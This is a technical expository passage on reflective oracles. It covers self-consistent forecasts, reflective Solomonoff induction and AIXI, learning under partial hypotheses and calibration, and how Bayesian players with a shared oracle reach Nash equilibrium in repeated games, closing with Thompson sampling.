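Reporting the smallest set that contains the probability resulting from its own announcement doesn't settle the answer, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both qualify. Heitzig's condition is stricter. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set C. The set C is strongly self-consistent if it consists of exactly the values f(C′) for all subsets C′ of C, including C itself and the empty set. A reader can then narrow C to any subset and act on that, and the resulting probability will still be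 in C. The value for the empty set is a baseline, the probability of the event if the oracle declines to answer.

Enlarging C adds subsets, so the collection of values f(C′) never shrinks. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a rule with this property has a smallest fixed point, and the oracle reports it.

In the coordination game, suppose the oracle announces a set of values for how likely each agent is to choose 1, and the agents act on the average of the set. Without an announcement, each agent chooses 1 with probability 0.5, so the set must contain 0.5. If the agents act on 0.5, which is above 1/3, both choose 1, so the set must also contain 1. Acting on 1, or on the average of 0.5 and 1, again leads both to choose 1. This adds no new values, so the answer is {0.5, 1}. If each agent instead chose 1 with probability 0.2 without an announcement, the same steps would lead to {0, 0.2}.

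The rule leaves the oracle no choice, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. In Heitzig's numerical version of the start-up example, the baseline is 0.4. The smallest set contains the values from 0.10 to about 0.26 and a few isolated points up to 0.4, but not 0.8 or 0.9. He also considers the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and all the self-fulfilling forecasts. That set runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so it is even-handed but gives the founder very little information. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, and someone still has to choose between them in advance.

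Requiring the answer to be an interval removes the isolated points. If higher forecasts never lead to lower probabilities, and people's reaction to a range always lies within the range of their reactions to its individual values, the interval runs from the baseline to the forecast that repeated announcements would settle on. For a baseline of 0.4, it would run from 0.1 to 0.4.

Applying any of these rules also requires knowing how people would react to every possible answer, although only their reaction to the answer given can be observed. A set of probabilities is also harder to act on than a single number. If an agent in the coordination game is told only that its partner chooses 1 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, it can't tell which action is better, because the threshold of 1/3 lies inside that range. It needs another rule for deciding with sets of probabilities, whereas a reflective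 oracle gives it an action directly.

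## How can a predictor learn about a world that contains it?

The agents in the examples so far start out with a correct model of their world. An agent without one has to learn from what it observes. The standard ideal of such learning is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It predicts an endless sequence of bits, one at a time, by taking a weighted average of the forecasts of all programs that output bits. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight. When a new bit arrives, the programs that gave it a high probability gain weight relative to the others.

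If a program has weight w, the mixture gives every string of bits at least w times the probability that the program gives it, because the program's share is one of the terms in the sum. A predictor that has such a bound for every member of a class is called a dominating mixture for the class. Dominance limits how badly the mixture can do. Suppose a program with weight 1/1024 predicts every bit correctly with certainty. The mixture then gives the observed string a probability of at least 1/1024, however long the string becomes. Each time the mixture gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the string's probability falls by at least half, so this can happen at most ten times in the infinite sequence.

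AIXI, an ideal agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, extends the idea to action. Its hypotheses take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the mixture, assuming that its later choices will also be the best available.

### Why the ideal predictor is missing from its own hypotheses

Suppose a program could calculate the mixture's forecasts to within 0.01. A second program, the contrarian, could then calculate each forecast and output a bit to which the mixture gives a probability of at most 0.51. The contrarian would be one of the hypotheses, with some weight w, so the mixture would have to give the contrarian's output a probability of at least w. But the mixture would give the first n bits a probability of at most 0.51ⁿ, which eventually falls below w. So no program can calculate the forecasts this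 accurately, and the contrarian is not among the hypotheses.

The contrarian is a plausible world, since one could treat a real predictor the same way, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor remark. AIXI has the same limitation, because its hypotheses leave out worlds that contain another agent as powerful as itself.

Kusum traces the problem to programs that may run forever. No program can list exactly the hypotheses that always produce a next bit, so Solomonoff induction also includes those that may stop producing output. We can approximate the mixture's probability for any string from below by running more programs for longer. But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, and this ratio can rise or fall as both estimates rise, so we can only approximate it in the limit.

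A halting oracle or any other deterministic oracle only moves the mismatch up a level, because machines with that oracle can act as the contrarian too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) presents the reflective oracle as an alternative to an infinite hierarchy of increasingly strong oracles.

### Reflective Solomonoff induction

We fix one reflective oracle. The reflective class is the set of distributions over bit sequences that machines with this oracle can produce. A hypothesis is a machine that takes the bits so far and outputs the next one, and completion fills in the forecast wherever the machine might run forever. Every machine is therefore a proper hypothesis, so a list of all machines is a list of all hypotheses. A machine with the oracle can find any hypothesis's forecast by binary search.

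The class also has to contain a dominating mixture. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor construct one by rejection sampling. Their predictor picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights, and accepts it with the probability that the hypothesis gives to the bits observed so far. It repeats this until it accepts a hypothesis, then runs that hypothesis to get the next bit and outputs that bit.

For example, suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the first gives the observed bits a probability of 0.8 while the second gives them 0.2. In any round, the predictor picks and accepts the first with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1. It therefore ends up with the first hypothesis four times out of five, which is the weight Bayes' rule gives that hypothesis after these observations. The predictor stops with probability 1 because it first uses the coin-flipping procedure from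 the definition of completion to convert each hypothesis into a machine that always stops.

The predictor is thus a machine with access to the oracle, and other machines can query the oracle about it. A new version of the contrarian queries the oracle about whether the predictor's next output is 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. This machine belongs to the reflective class, so the predictor has to learn it.

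Suppose the contrarian starts with a weight of 0.1, and the other hypotheses together always forecast 1 with probability 0.9. The predictor's first forecast is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the oracle answers 1 and the contrarian outputs 0. The other hypotheses gave this bit a probability of only 0.1, so the contrarian's weight rises to about 0.53. For the second bit, the others contribute about 0.43 to the forecast. If the contrarian were certain to output 0, the forecast would stay at 0.43, and the contrarian would have to output 1. If it were certain to output 1, the forecast would be about 0.95, and it would have to output 0. It must therefore output 1 with probability of about 0.14, which makes the forecast exactly 0.5 and allows the oracle to randomise.

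At this point the forecast of 0.5 is still far from the true probability of 0.14, but the two converge to 1/2 as the contrarian's weight approaches 1. Dominance also limits how often the forecast can differ from 1/2. Whenever it does, the contrarian outputs the bit that the predictor considered less likely, so the ratio of the contrarian's probability for the observed string to the predictor's more than doubles. If the contrarian's initial weight is 1/1024, this ratio can never exceed 1024, and the other steps do not lower its logarithm on average. Since 1024 = 2^10, the forecast differs from 1/2 at most ten times on average.

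Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor state the general result that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any world that a machine with the oracle can generate, including worlds that contain the predictor.

### A mixture that refers to itself

Rejection sampling needs weights that a machine can calculate to any chosen accuracy. Theorists often prefer to give a hypothesis the weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description. A machine can search for shorter descriptions, but it generally cannot determine when it has found the shortest, so it can calculate only lower bounds on the weight. These weights may also add up to less than 1, by an amount that the machine cannot calculate.

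A comment under *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that rejection sampling does not work with such weights. If the weights add up to 0.75, for example, each attempt to pick a hypothesis runs for ever with probability 0.25. When the observed string is long, the predictor might accept a hypothesis only once in a million rounds, in which case it will almost certainly run for ever before it accepts one. Completion would still supply a forecast, but one almost unrelated to the hypotheses.

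Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a machine Q that uses its own completed probabilities. They construct Q for players' strategies, but the same construction works for bits. Q has to output each possible next bit with a suitable probability, which it can do if it can approximate that probability from below. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, assigns growing parts of that range to the two bits, and outputs the bit whose part first covers the number. Q can't do this with the mixture's real forecast, because the forecast is a ratio whose estimates may fall, and Q can't take back a bit it has already output.

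The numerator of the ratio, the weighted probability of the observed string followed by the new bit, causes no difficulty, since its estimates only rise. Q replaces the denominator with the completed probability that Q itself gives to the observed string. It obtains its own source code by quining and finds this number by binary search, without running itself. The number depends only on Q's forecasts for earlier bits. With H(x) for the probability that hypothesis H gives to string x, and Q̄ for the completed version of Q, the rule is:

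P(Q outputs b after x) = (sum over all H of w_H × H(xb)) / Q̄(x)

For example, suppose there are only two hypotheses, A with weight 0.5 and B with weight 0.25. A always gives 1 a probability of 0.8, and B always gives it 0.4. For the first bit, the denominator is 1. Q outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.25, and runs forever with probability 0.25. Suppose the oracle completes this distribution by giving 1 a probability of 0.6.

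The weighted probability of the string 11 is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.36. If the first bit is 1, Q divides this by its own completed probability for that bit, 0.6, and outputs a second 1 with probability 0.6. Completion can only raise this probability, so Q's completed probability for 11 is at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This matches the weighted sum because the division at the second step cancels whatever the oracle added at the first.

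The same cancellation happens at every later step, so Q̄ gives each string at least as much probability as the weighted sum does, and it dominates every hypothesis. This also keeps the rule consistent, because Q's probabilities for the two bits never add up to more than 1. Their sum is the weighted probability of the observed string divided by Q̄'s probability for it. The denominator is never zero, because the hypotheses include machines, such as a fair coin, that give every string a positive probability.

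If the weights add up to 1, Q̄ is the mixture itself. If they add up to less, Q̄ may distribute the missing probability oddly, and its forecasts may not match those of a rescaled mixture. The learning results still hold, because they rely only on dominance and on Q̄ being a member of the class.

### Choosing actions over a long future

For reflective AIXI, a hypothesis also takes the agent's past actions as input. *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* describes how this works with an oracle that handles one bit at a time. Each hypothesis is a machine that receives all earlier actions and observations, plus any bits of the next observation it has already produced, and outputs the following bit.

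The agent needs the long-run value of each action. Wyeth and colleagues define this as the expected sum of future rewards if the agent continues optimally, with later rewards discounted so that the sum is finite, and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. To estimate the value, the agent looks ahead a fixed number of steps, averaging over the possible observations at each step and choosing the best action at each later one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after step 44 adds less than 0.01 to the rescaled value. The agent can reach any desired accuracy by looking further ahead, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps.

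But estimates do not always identify the best action. Suppose one action brings a reward of 0.5 at every step, and another brings 0 at the first step and 1 at every later step. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the first step has half the total weight, so both actions are worth exactly 0.5. An agent that refines its estimates until one action is clearly better will therefore never act here.

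The agent can use the comparison machine from the single-choice case, with long-run values in place of immediate utilities, and again needs only one call to the oracle. If each step counts 0.6 times as much as the one before, the delayed reward is worth 0.6, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.55, and the oracle always selects the delayed reward. If the values are equal, the oracle may give either answer with any probability, and the agent acts immediately and loses nothing. Repeating this comparison at every step gives an optimal strategy, which therefore also belongs to the reflective class.

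Exact ties also make ordinary AIXI hard to approximate. The estimated values of two equally good actions can keep changing order, so the action that looks best may never settle. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is not limit-computable, but that a version is limit-computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best one. Reflective AIXI does not need the margin. With a limit-computable reflective oracle, the probability of each action converges even at a tie, because the entries in the oracle's table converge, including its answer to the comparison between the tied actions.

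*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore considers reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to agents that are part of their world. In principle, one can run the approximation, stop at any time, and take the action it gives at that point. But no computable bound exists on how long a good approximation takes, so the method is still far from practical. The paper also stresses that the agent's learning problem is realisable, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. This holds for environments that contain other agents with the same oracle, which the next section discusses.

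### Rules that govern only some of the bits

These guarantees assume that a machine with the oracle generates the whole sequence. In many learning problems, only part of the sequence follows a rule. Kusum gives the example of a predictor that sees a series of inputs and forecasts a label for each. The labels may follow a simple rule even if an adversary picks the inputs. In the simplest case, every even bit repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits can be anything.

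Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn this rule. Kusum cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, who build a sequence by using the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits. The rule holds throughout the sequence, but at infinitely many even positions the predictor gives the correct bit a probability that is below 1 by at least some fixed amount. They also show that a rescaled version, whose forecasts for the two bits always add to 1, learns every computable rule of this kind.

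The reflective predictor learns them too, and Kusum's proof relies on hypotheses being able to use the predictor's forecasts. One such hypothesis copies the predictor's forecast for each odd bit and predicts with certainty that each even bit repeats the one before. A machine with the oracle can calculate these forecasts, so the hypothesis is in the reflective class and the predictor dominates it. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, no program can look up the predictor's forecasts, so the proof can't make this comparison.

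Suppose the comparison hypothesis has weight 2⁻²⁰. The predictor then gives any observed string at least 2⁻²⁰ times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Both make the same forecasts for the odd bits, so those factors cancel. The hypothesis gives each correct even bit a probability of 1, so the product of the predictor's probabilities for the correct even bits must be at least 2⁻²⁰. The predictor can therefore give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, and 0.9 or less at most 131 times. Its probabilities for the correct even bits converge to 1, however the odd bits are chosen.

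### Hypotheses that give only a range

Kusum extends the argument to rules that place the probability of the next bit between two limits. A rule might specify that after two 1s in a row, the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and set no limits in other cases. Many processes satisfy this rule, including some that no machine with the oracle could generate.

The comparison hypothesis now moves each of the predictor's forecasts to the nearest value that the rule permits, and leaves unchanged any forecast already within the permitted range. If the predictor forecasts 0.3 where the rule requires 0.6 to 0.8, the hypothesis forecasts 0.6. For any true probability in that range, 0.6 scores better on average than 0.3, where the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurs. The hypothesis therefore gains on average whenever the predictor's forecast is outside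 the range, and dominance limits the total gain.

Let d be the distance between a forecast and the permitted range, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the limits. For any process that obeys the rule, Kusum proves:

2 × (expected sum of d² over all forecasts) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2

C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If K + C is 100, the expected number of times the predictor misses the range by more than 0.1 is below 3,500 over an infinite sequence. The theorem gives no value for C, so this limit can't be calculated for any particular rule, but the theorem does imply that d converges to zero with probability 1. An appendix proves a similar bound for events in the next m bits, such as at least one 1 in the next ten, with a limit roughly m times as large.

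An earlier theorem by Vanessa Kosoy covers a wider range of incomplete hypotheses, but it applies to a forecaster built specially for them. Kusum's theorem applies to the reflective Solomonoff predictor itself and includes an error bound.

If the two limits are equal, the rule gives an exact probability for some of the bits, such as 0.7 for every even bit, and the predictor's forecasts for those bits converge to these probabilities. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had asked whether their result for the rescaled ordinary predictor extends to such random rules. Kusum answers the question for the reflective predictor but leaves it open for the ordinary one.

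### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the occasions on which it forecasts 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. A. P. Dawid proved in 1982 that any predictor that uses Bayes' rule expects itself to be calibrated, but it may be wrong if the world does not match its hypotheses. Kusum proves a form of calibration without assuming anything about where the sequence of events comes from.

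The proof compares the predictor with hypotheses that adjust its forecasts. Suppose the predictor often forecasts 0.7, but a 1 follows 80% of the time. A hypothesis could raise these forecasts to 0.721 and copy all the others. The ratio of its probability for the observed sequence to the predictor's would then grow by about 0.9% per adjusted forecast on average, and would exceed 10³⁹ after 10,000 of them. Dominance rules out unlimited growth of this ratio, so the error cannot persist. A hypothesis that lowers the forecasts rules out errors in the other direction.

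Calibration in this sense applies to ranges with soft edges, where forecasts near an edge count for less. Without soft edges, no forecaster could succeed on every sequence. For example, if the next bit is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise, every forecaster is miscalibrated either on forecasts of at least 1/2 or on forecasts below 1/2. With soft edges, forecasts slightly above and slightly below 1/2 count almost equally, so their errors can cancel. Forecasts above 0.6 would still always be followed by 0, so the theorem implies that the predictor eventually stops making them.

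The result covers only ranges in which the total weight of the predictor's forecasts grows without limit. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. For example, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated on a sequence that alternates between 0 and 1. The reflective predictor does better on this sequence because it also learns the pattern.

### Recovering the hypotheses from the forecasts

Any hypothesis that a machine can calculate from the predictor's forecasts belongs to the reflective class. Dominance alone does not guarantee the converse, that a machine can calculate every hypothesis in the class from the forecasts. For any distribution that gives every string a positive probability, Kusum constructs a second one that stays within a factor of two of it but that no program can calculate from the first.

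The construction encodes in the second distribution a sequence of bits that no program can calculate from the first. After the nth of the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, it doubles or halves the first distribution's odds that the next bit is 1, depending on the nth encoded bit. Any infinite sequence begins with at most one of these strings, so at most one forecast changes, and no string's probability changes by more than a factor of two. But no program can calculate the second distribution from the first, because it could then compare the odds and recover the encoded bits.

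Kusum uses the same strings to build a predictor that does contain the whole class. Each string is assigned to one forecast by one hypothesis. If that forecast is p, the new predictor's forecast after the string is 1/3 + p/3. For example, 0.6 becomes about 0.533, and multiplying by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers the original forecast. After any other string, the new predictor makes the same forecast as the old one.

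The changed forecasts lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and any sequence meets at most one of them. The new predictor therefore gives every string at least a third of the probability that the old one gives it, so it still dominates the class. Its forecasts are enough to calculate every hypothesis without further access to the oracle. The shortest description of a hypothesis in terms of these forecasts is as long as its shortest program with the oracle, up to a constant. But recovering a hypothesis may require forecasts after strings that never occur, so the forecasts on the actual sequence would not be enough.

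Kusum leaves open whether the original predictor already contains the whole class in this way, and whether some dominating mixture within the reflective class doesn't contain it. The example with the hidden bits doesn't answer the second question, because the distribution it produces may lie outside the class.

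## Can players who must learn about each other reach equilibrium?

The equilibrium theorem for reflective oracles covers agents that already know the game and each other's programs. Players who don't know these things could try to learn them from experience, much as the reflective Solomonoff predictor learns about its world. But a player's moves depend on what it has learned so far, so each player must predict opponents whose behaviour changes in response to its own.

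### A theorem about learning in repeated games

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which this kind of learning succeeds. The players repeat the same game forever, and everyone sees all past moves. A strategy is now a plan for the whole repeated game, giving the probability of each move after every possible history. Each player knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily the others', and starts with beliefs about the strategies each opponent might use. It updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule after every round and always follows the strategy with the highest expected total payoff, with later rounds counting for less.

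Kalai and Lehrer assume that each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies that the others really use. This probability is the grain of truth, and it may be as small as one in a billion. They prove that the players then come to forecast accurately, and eventually play almost as they would in some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The two results are connected because a player that forecasts accurately and maximises its expected payoff is giving a best response to what the others really do, and when all players do this, they are in equilibrium.

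Wyeth and colleagues describe an example from the 1993 paper, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that in each round both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. The players consider only grim-trigger strategies. A player using such a strategy plans to cooperate either until a chosen round or forever, but defects in every later round once either player has defected.

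Against an opponent of this kind, a player only has to decide when to defect first. After the first defection the opponent will always defect, so the best reply is to defect too. A player's best reply is therefore another grim-trigger strategy, whatever weights it gives to its opponent's possible strategies. If both players give every strategy in the class some weight, both have a grain of truth.

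The outcome depends on the weights. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A player might give almost 90% to an opponent that never defects first, almost 10% to one that plans to defect in round 10, and a tiny weight to each of the others. That player does best never to defect first. If the two main weights are instead 5% and 95%, the player does best to defect in round 9. Two players with the first set of beliefs cooperate forever, while two players with the second set defect from round 9 on. Both pairs are in equilibrium from round 9 on.

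### Why the condition seemed out of reach

This example works only because the class is so small. Leike and colleagues point out that it breaks down if we add tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose a player assigns 80% probability to an opponent that plans to defect in round 10 and 20% to one that plays tit-for-tat. The player's best strategy in the enlarged class never defects first. But the player can do better by defecting in round 10 and seeing what the opponent does in that round. If the opponent cooperates, it must be playing tit-for-tat, and the player can restore mutual cooperation by cooperating again. No strategy in the class defects first and then returns to cooperation, so an opponent that considers only the class gives this player's strategy no probability.

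The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains best replies to beliefs about the class itself. The class of all computable strategies doesn't qualify, because a player that considers every program as a possible opponent generally can't compute its own best reply. The class of all strategies contains its own best replies, but it is uncountable, so no distribution can give every member a positive probability. At the other extreme, the strategies of a single Nash equilibrium also form a class that contains its own best replies, but players who consider only those strategies have nothing to learn.

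Even in Matching Pennies, players with natural beliefs can give no weight to the strategy their opponent actually uses. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider players who each believe that the other flips a coin with a fixed but unknown bias in every round. Suppose the Matcher starts out regarding every bias as equally likely and has seen six heads in ten rounds. It then expects heads with probability 7/12, so it plays heads with certainty. When its estimate is below 1/2, it plays tails with certainty. The Mismatcher reasons in the same way. Apart from exact ties, both players therefore make definite moves that depend on the history, while each believes that the other keeps flipping the same coin.

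An outside observer might still see the frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium. This happens in Matching Pennies under fictitious play, where each player responds to the past frequencies of the other's moves. But the players don't learn to predict each other, since each keeps expecting heads and tails to be roughly equally likely when the opponent is about to make a definite move.

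The economist John Nachbar argued in papers published in 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty is general. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise his results, they apply to games like Matching Pennies, in which no move is always at least as good as the others and a player does worse if its opponent knows its move in advance. In such games, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves.
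- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, give another strategy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every randomised strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class makes only moves to which the randomised one gives more than a certain fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best reply within the class.

The conflict arises roughly as follows. By consistency, the class contains a good reply to the Matcher's beliefs, and by purity it contains a deterministic version of this reply, S. By symmetry, it also contains the strategy that plays the opposite of S after every history. If the Matcher plays S and the Mismatcher plays this opposite strategy, the Mismatcher wins every round. But by learnability, the Matcher learns to predict the Mismatcher's moves and could then win by matching them, so S was not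 a good reply.

Foster and Young change the payoffs and make no assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs. In their version of Matching Pennies, the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on the moves, and neither player knows how much the other values these prizes. If both players predict each other well, at least one must randomise, because with any pair of definite moves the loser would do better by switching. But a rational player randomises only if its two moves have exactly equal expected payoffs.

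Suppose the moves so far lead one player to expect heads with probability 0.127. It will then randomise only if its values for the four prizes satisfy an exact equation. Only finitely many histories are possible at that point, so the player can have only finitely many forecasts, and each gives one such equation. If the player's values are drawn from a continuous distribution before play begins, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

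James Jordan used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round, and Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead. They start with a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives all moves positive probability. They then change each payoff once by a small random amount. They prove that, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play does not come close to equilibrium. This holds for any rule by which rational players learn from the moves they observe.

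### A class that contains its own best replies

Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem with the reflective class, which here means all strategies that machines with one fixed reflective oracle can follow. These include every computable strategy.

Each player must respond to its subjective environment, which combines the game with all the other players. If machines with the oracle compute the other players' strategies and a program computes the game, another machine with the oracle can compute the subjective environment to any chosen accuracy. It calculates the probability of each complete history and adds up the probabilities of histories that look the same to the player. For example, if a player in a three-player game sees only its own winnings, the machine adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of the others' moves that lead to the same winnings.

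A best reply to the subjective environment also belongs to the reflective class. The player's machine estimates the long-run value of each move and compares moves by calling the oracle, as reflective AIXI does.

If the players know each other's strategies, this is all they need for an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues use Kleene's recursion theorem to write a set of machines that each compute a best reply to the others. The machines' strategies are best replies even after histories that never occur in play, so they form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

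Players who don't know each other's strategies need beliefs about them. Suppose each player expects every opponent to follow the dominating mixture for the reflective class. This mixture is the self-referential predictor from the last section, with moves in place of bits. It belongs to the class, so a machine with the oracle can compute the environment the player expects, and the player's best reply to that environment is in the class too. The mixture gives positive weight to every strategy in the class, including this reply. So if all players form their beliefs this way, each has a grain of truth about the others.

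Wyeth and colleagues can then apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to any repeated game with computable payoffs. For every ε above 0, with probability 1, the players will from some round on play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could raise its expected payoff by more than ε by changing only its own strategy. "Almost" means that, with high probability, the odds of what happens next are within a small margin of the odds in that equilibrium. The theorem covers only actual play, so a player may still be wrong about how its opponent would react to a move that neither of them ever makes.

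In 2016, Leike and colleagues claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem "immediately implies" convergence for Bayesian players with a reflective oracle, but they gave no proof. The theorem requires each player to have separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy, and Leike and colleagues had only constructed a class of environments. Wyeth and colleagues therefore construct a class of strategies and a mixture over it, and check the theorem's conditions.

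They also correct the earlier paper's claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian. The theorem assumes that all players are Bayesian, but they needn't know this about each other, because their beliefs already cover every strategy in the class. For the same reason, players don't assume that an opponent maximises its payoffs, so knowing those payoffs wouldn't help them.

### Repeated Matching Pennies

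In repeated Matching Pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best reply, so it has no reason to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle, which can answer randomly when the two choices are exactly tied.

A simplified example shows how this can happen before the players know each other. Suppose each player gives weight 0.6 to the other's actual strategy and weight 0.4 to a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. If the Mismatcher plays heads with probability n, the Matcher forecasts heads with probability 0.6n + 0.36.

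If n were 1, this forecast would be 0.96, and the Matcher would play heads. The Mismatcher's forecast for the Matcher would then also be 0.96, so the Mismatcher would play tails, which contradicts n = 1. If n were 0, the Matcher's forecast would be 0.36, and it would play tails. The Mismatcher's forecast would then also be 0.36, so it would play heads, which contradicts n = 0. The Mismatcher must therefore randomise, which it does only if its forecast for the Matcher is exactly 1/2. For that, the Matcher must play heads with probability 0.14/0.6, or about 0.23. So the Matcher also randomises, and the same calculation gives the same value for n.

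In this round, each player forecasts heads with probability 1/2, although the other's actual probability of heads is 0.23. Suppose both show tails. The actual strategies gave tails a probability of 0.77, while the coin gave it only 0.1, so the weight each player assigns to the other's actual strategy rises from 0.6 to 0.92. In the next round, each player must play heads with probability about 0.47 to keep the other's forecast at 1/2. If a player instead shows heads in this round, the opponent's weight on that player's actual strategy temporarily falls to 0.28. As both weights approach 1, the actual probabilities of heads approach 1/2 and the forecasts become accurate.

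Wyeth and colleagues think their theorem supports the importance of Nash equilibrium in game theory. They see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to start by playing an equilibrium. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors has usually chosen rock, paper is a better reply than choosing evenly among all three. Under their theorem, players who reason this way still approach an equilibrium, as long as they share an oracle.

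### How the reflective class avoids the impossibility results

The reflective class meets all of Nachbar's conditions except purity. Learnability follows from the dominating mixture. Caution and symmetry hold because the class contains every computable modification of its strategies, and consistency holds because it contains best replies.

Wyeth and colleagues show that purity fails by listing all machines that can consult the oracle and constructing a randomised strategy from the list. In round 50, for example, this strategy queries the oracle on whether machine 50 would play heads with probability above 1/2 after the history so far, then plays tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Every deterministic strategy in the class has a machine on the list. If that is machine 50, the randomised strategy is certain to make the opposite move in round 50. Each deterministic strategy therefore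 eventually makes a move that has probability zero under the randomised strategy, so none can meet the purity condition.

The randomised strategy's own machine is also on the list. In the round matching its place on the list, the strategy queries the oracle about itself and does the opposite, as the liar does, so it plays heads or tails with even odds.

Without purity, the argument against the Matcher fails at the step that replaces its good reply with a deterministic strategy S, because the class may contain only randomised versions of that reply. If the Matcher plays heads and tails with even odds, swapping the two moves gives a strategy with the same odds, and the Mismatcher wins only half the time with it.

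Foster and Young's theorem does not apply because it requires payoffs that can take any real value within some range, whereas the convergence theorem covers only payoffs that a program can compute. There are only countably many programs, so a payoff drawn from a continuous distribution is computable with probability zero. Restricting payoffs to computable ones is a serious limitation if we think of payoffs as tastes that vary continuously, but not if we think of players and games as programs.

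Wyeth and colleagues add that a reflective oracle can systematically make players exactly indifferent between moves, which would be an unlikely coincidence in Foster and Young's setting. The mixture includes machines that may run for ever, and the oracle determines how their distributions are completed. This gives it enough influence over the players' forecasts to make the two moves in Matching Pennies exactly equal in value.

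### Players who do not know the game

Leike and colleagues also study players who, unlike those discussed so far, don't know which game they are playing. The game may be a single endless one instead of a short one repeated, and the players may see only part of what happens. They need not know that other players exist. Each player treats everything outside itself as a single unknown environment, and its hypotheses are all the environments that machines with the oracle can produce. Its subjective environment is always one of these hypotheses, so the player gives it positive weight from the start.

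But this is no longer enough for Bayesian players. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players play repeated Matching Pennies without knowing the game. The Matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the Mismatcher always plays heads, so the Matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the Mismatcher one third. If the other's sequence stayed the same, either could win every round, the Matcher by always playing heads and the Mismatcher by repeating tails, tails, heads.

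Both players avoid this because of what they believe would follow. Suppose the Mismatcher gives weight 0.01 to its real environment and 0.99 to one that behaves identically as long as it plays heads, but gives no further reward once it has played tails. A patient Mismatcher values playing heads for ever at about 1/3, and any strategy that includes tails soon at little more than 0.01. So it plays heads. Both hypotheses then predict the same observations, and their weights never change. Leike and Hutter call beliefs of this kind a dogmatic prior.

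Both players in this example correctly predict what they will observe, yet neither plays close to a best response. They can hold such beliefs only because they don't know what game they are playing. If the Mismatcher knew that it was playing Matching Pennies, it would know that it could win half the rounds on average by flipping a fair coin, whatever its opponent did, so it wouldn't settle for winning a third.

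The Bayesian player's caution is sound reasoning. Some environments contain traps, where one wrong action causes a permanent loss, and a player that tries everything will fall into them. If the player considers a trap likely enough, avoiding it maximises expected payoff. But the player then never finds out whether the trap exists, so its initial beliefs can influence its behaviour for ever.

### Thompson sampling

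Players can avoid this problem by using Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. A player draws one hypothesis at random according to the hypotheses' current weights, instead of averaging over all of them. For a while it takes the actions that would be best if that hypothesis were true, then it draws again using the updated weights.

The player has to follow each hypothesis long enough to carry out plans whose rewards come late, so it continues until the remaining steps count for at most a small fraction of the total. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and this fraction is 0.01, the player draws a new hypothesis after 44 steps. The fraction has to shrink towards zero over time, so the periods become longer. At 0.001, a period lasts 66 steps.

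In the example with the dogmatic prior, the Mismatcher would draw its real environment about once in a hundred draws. While acting on that draw, the Mismatcher would play tails, tails, heads, and it would win every round if the Matcher kept to its own sequence. The first win with tails would refute the hypothesis that playing tails ends all rewards, so the Mismatcher would drop that hypothesis.

Leike and other colleagues proved in 2016 that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. A player's shortfall at any time is the difference between the best value still possible and the value of the player's strategy from then on. Asymptotic optimality in mean says that the expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment in the class.

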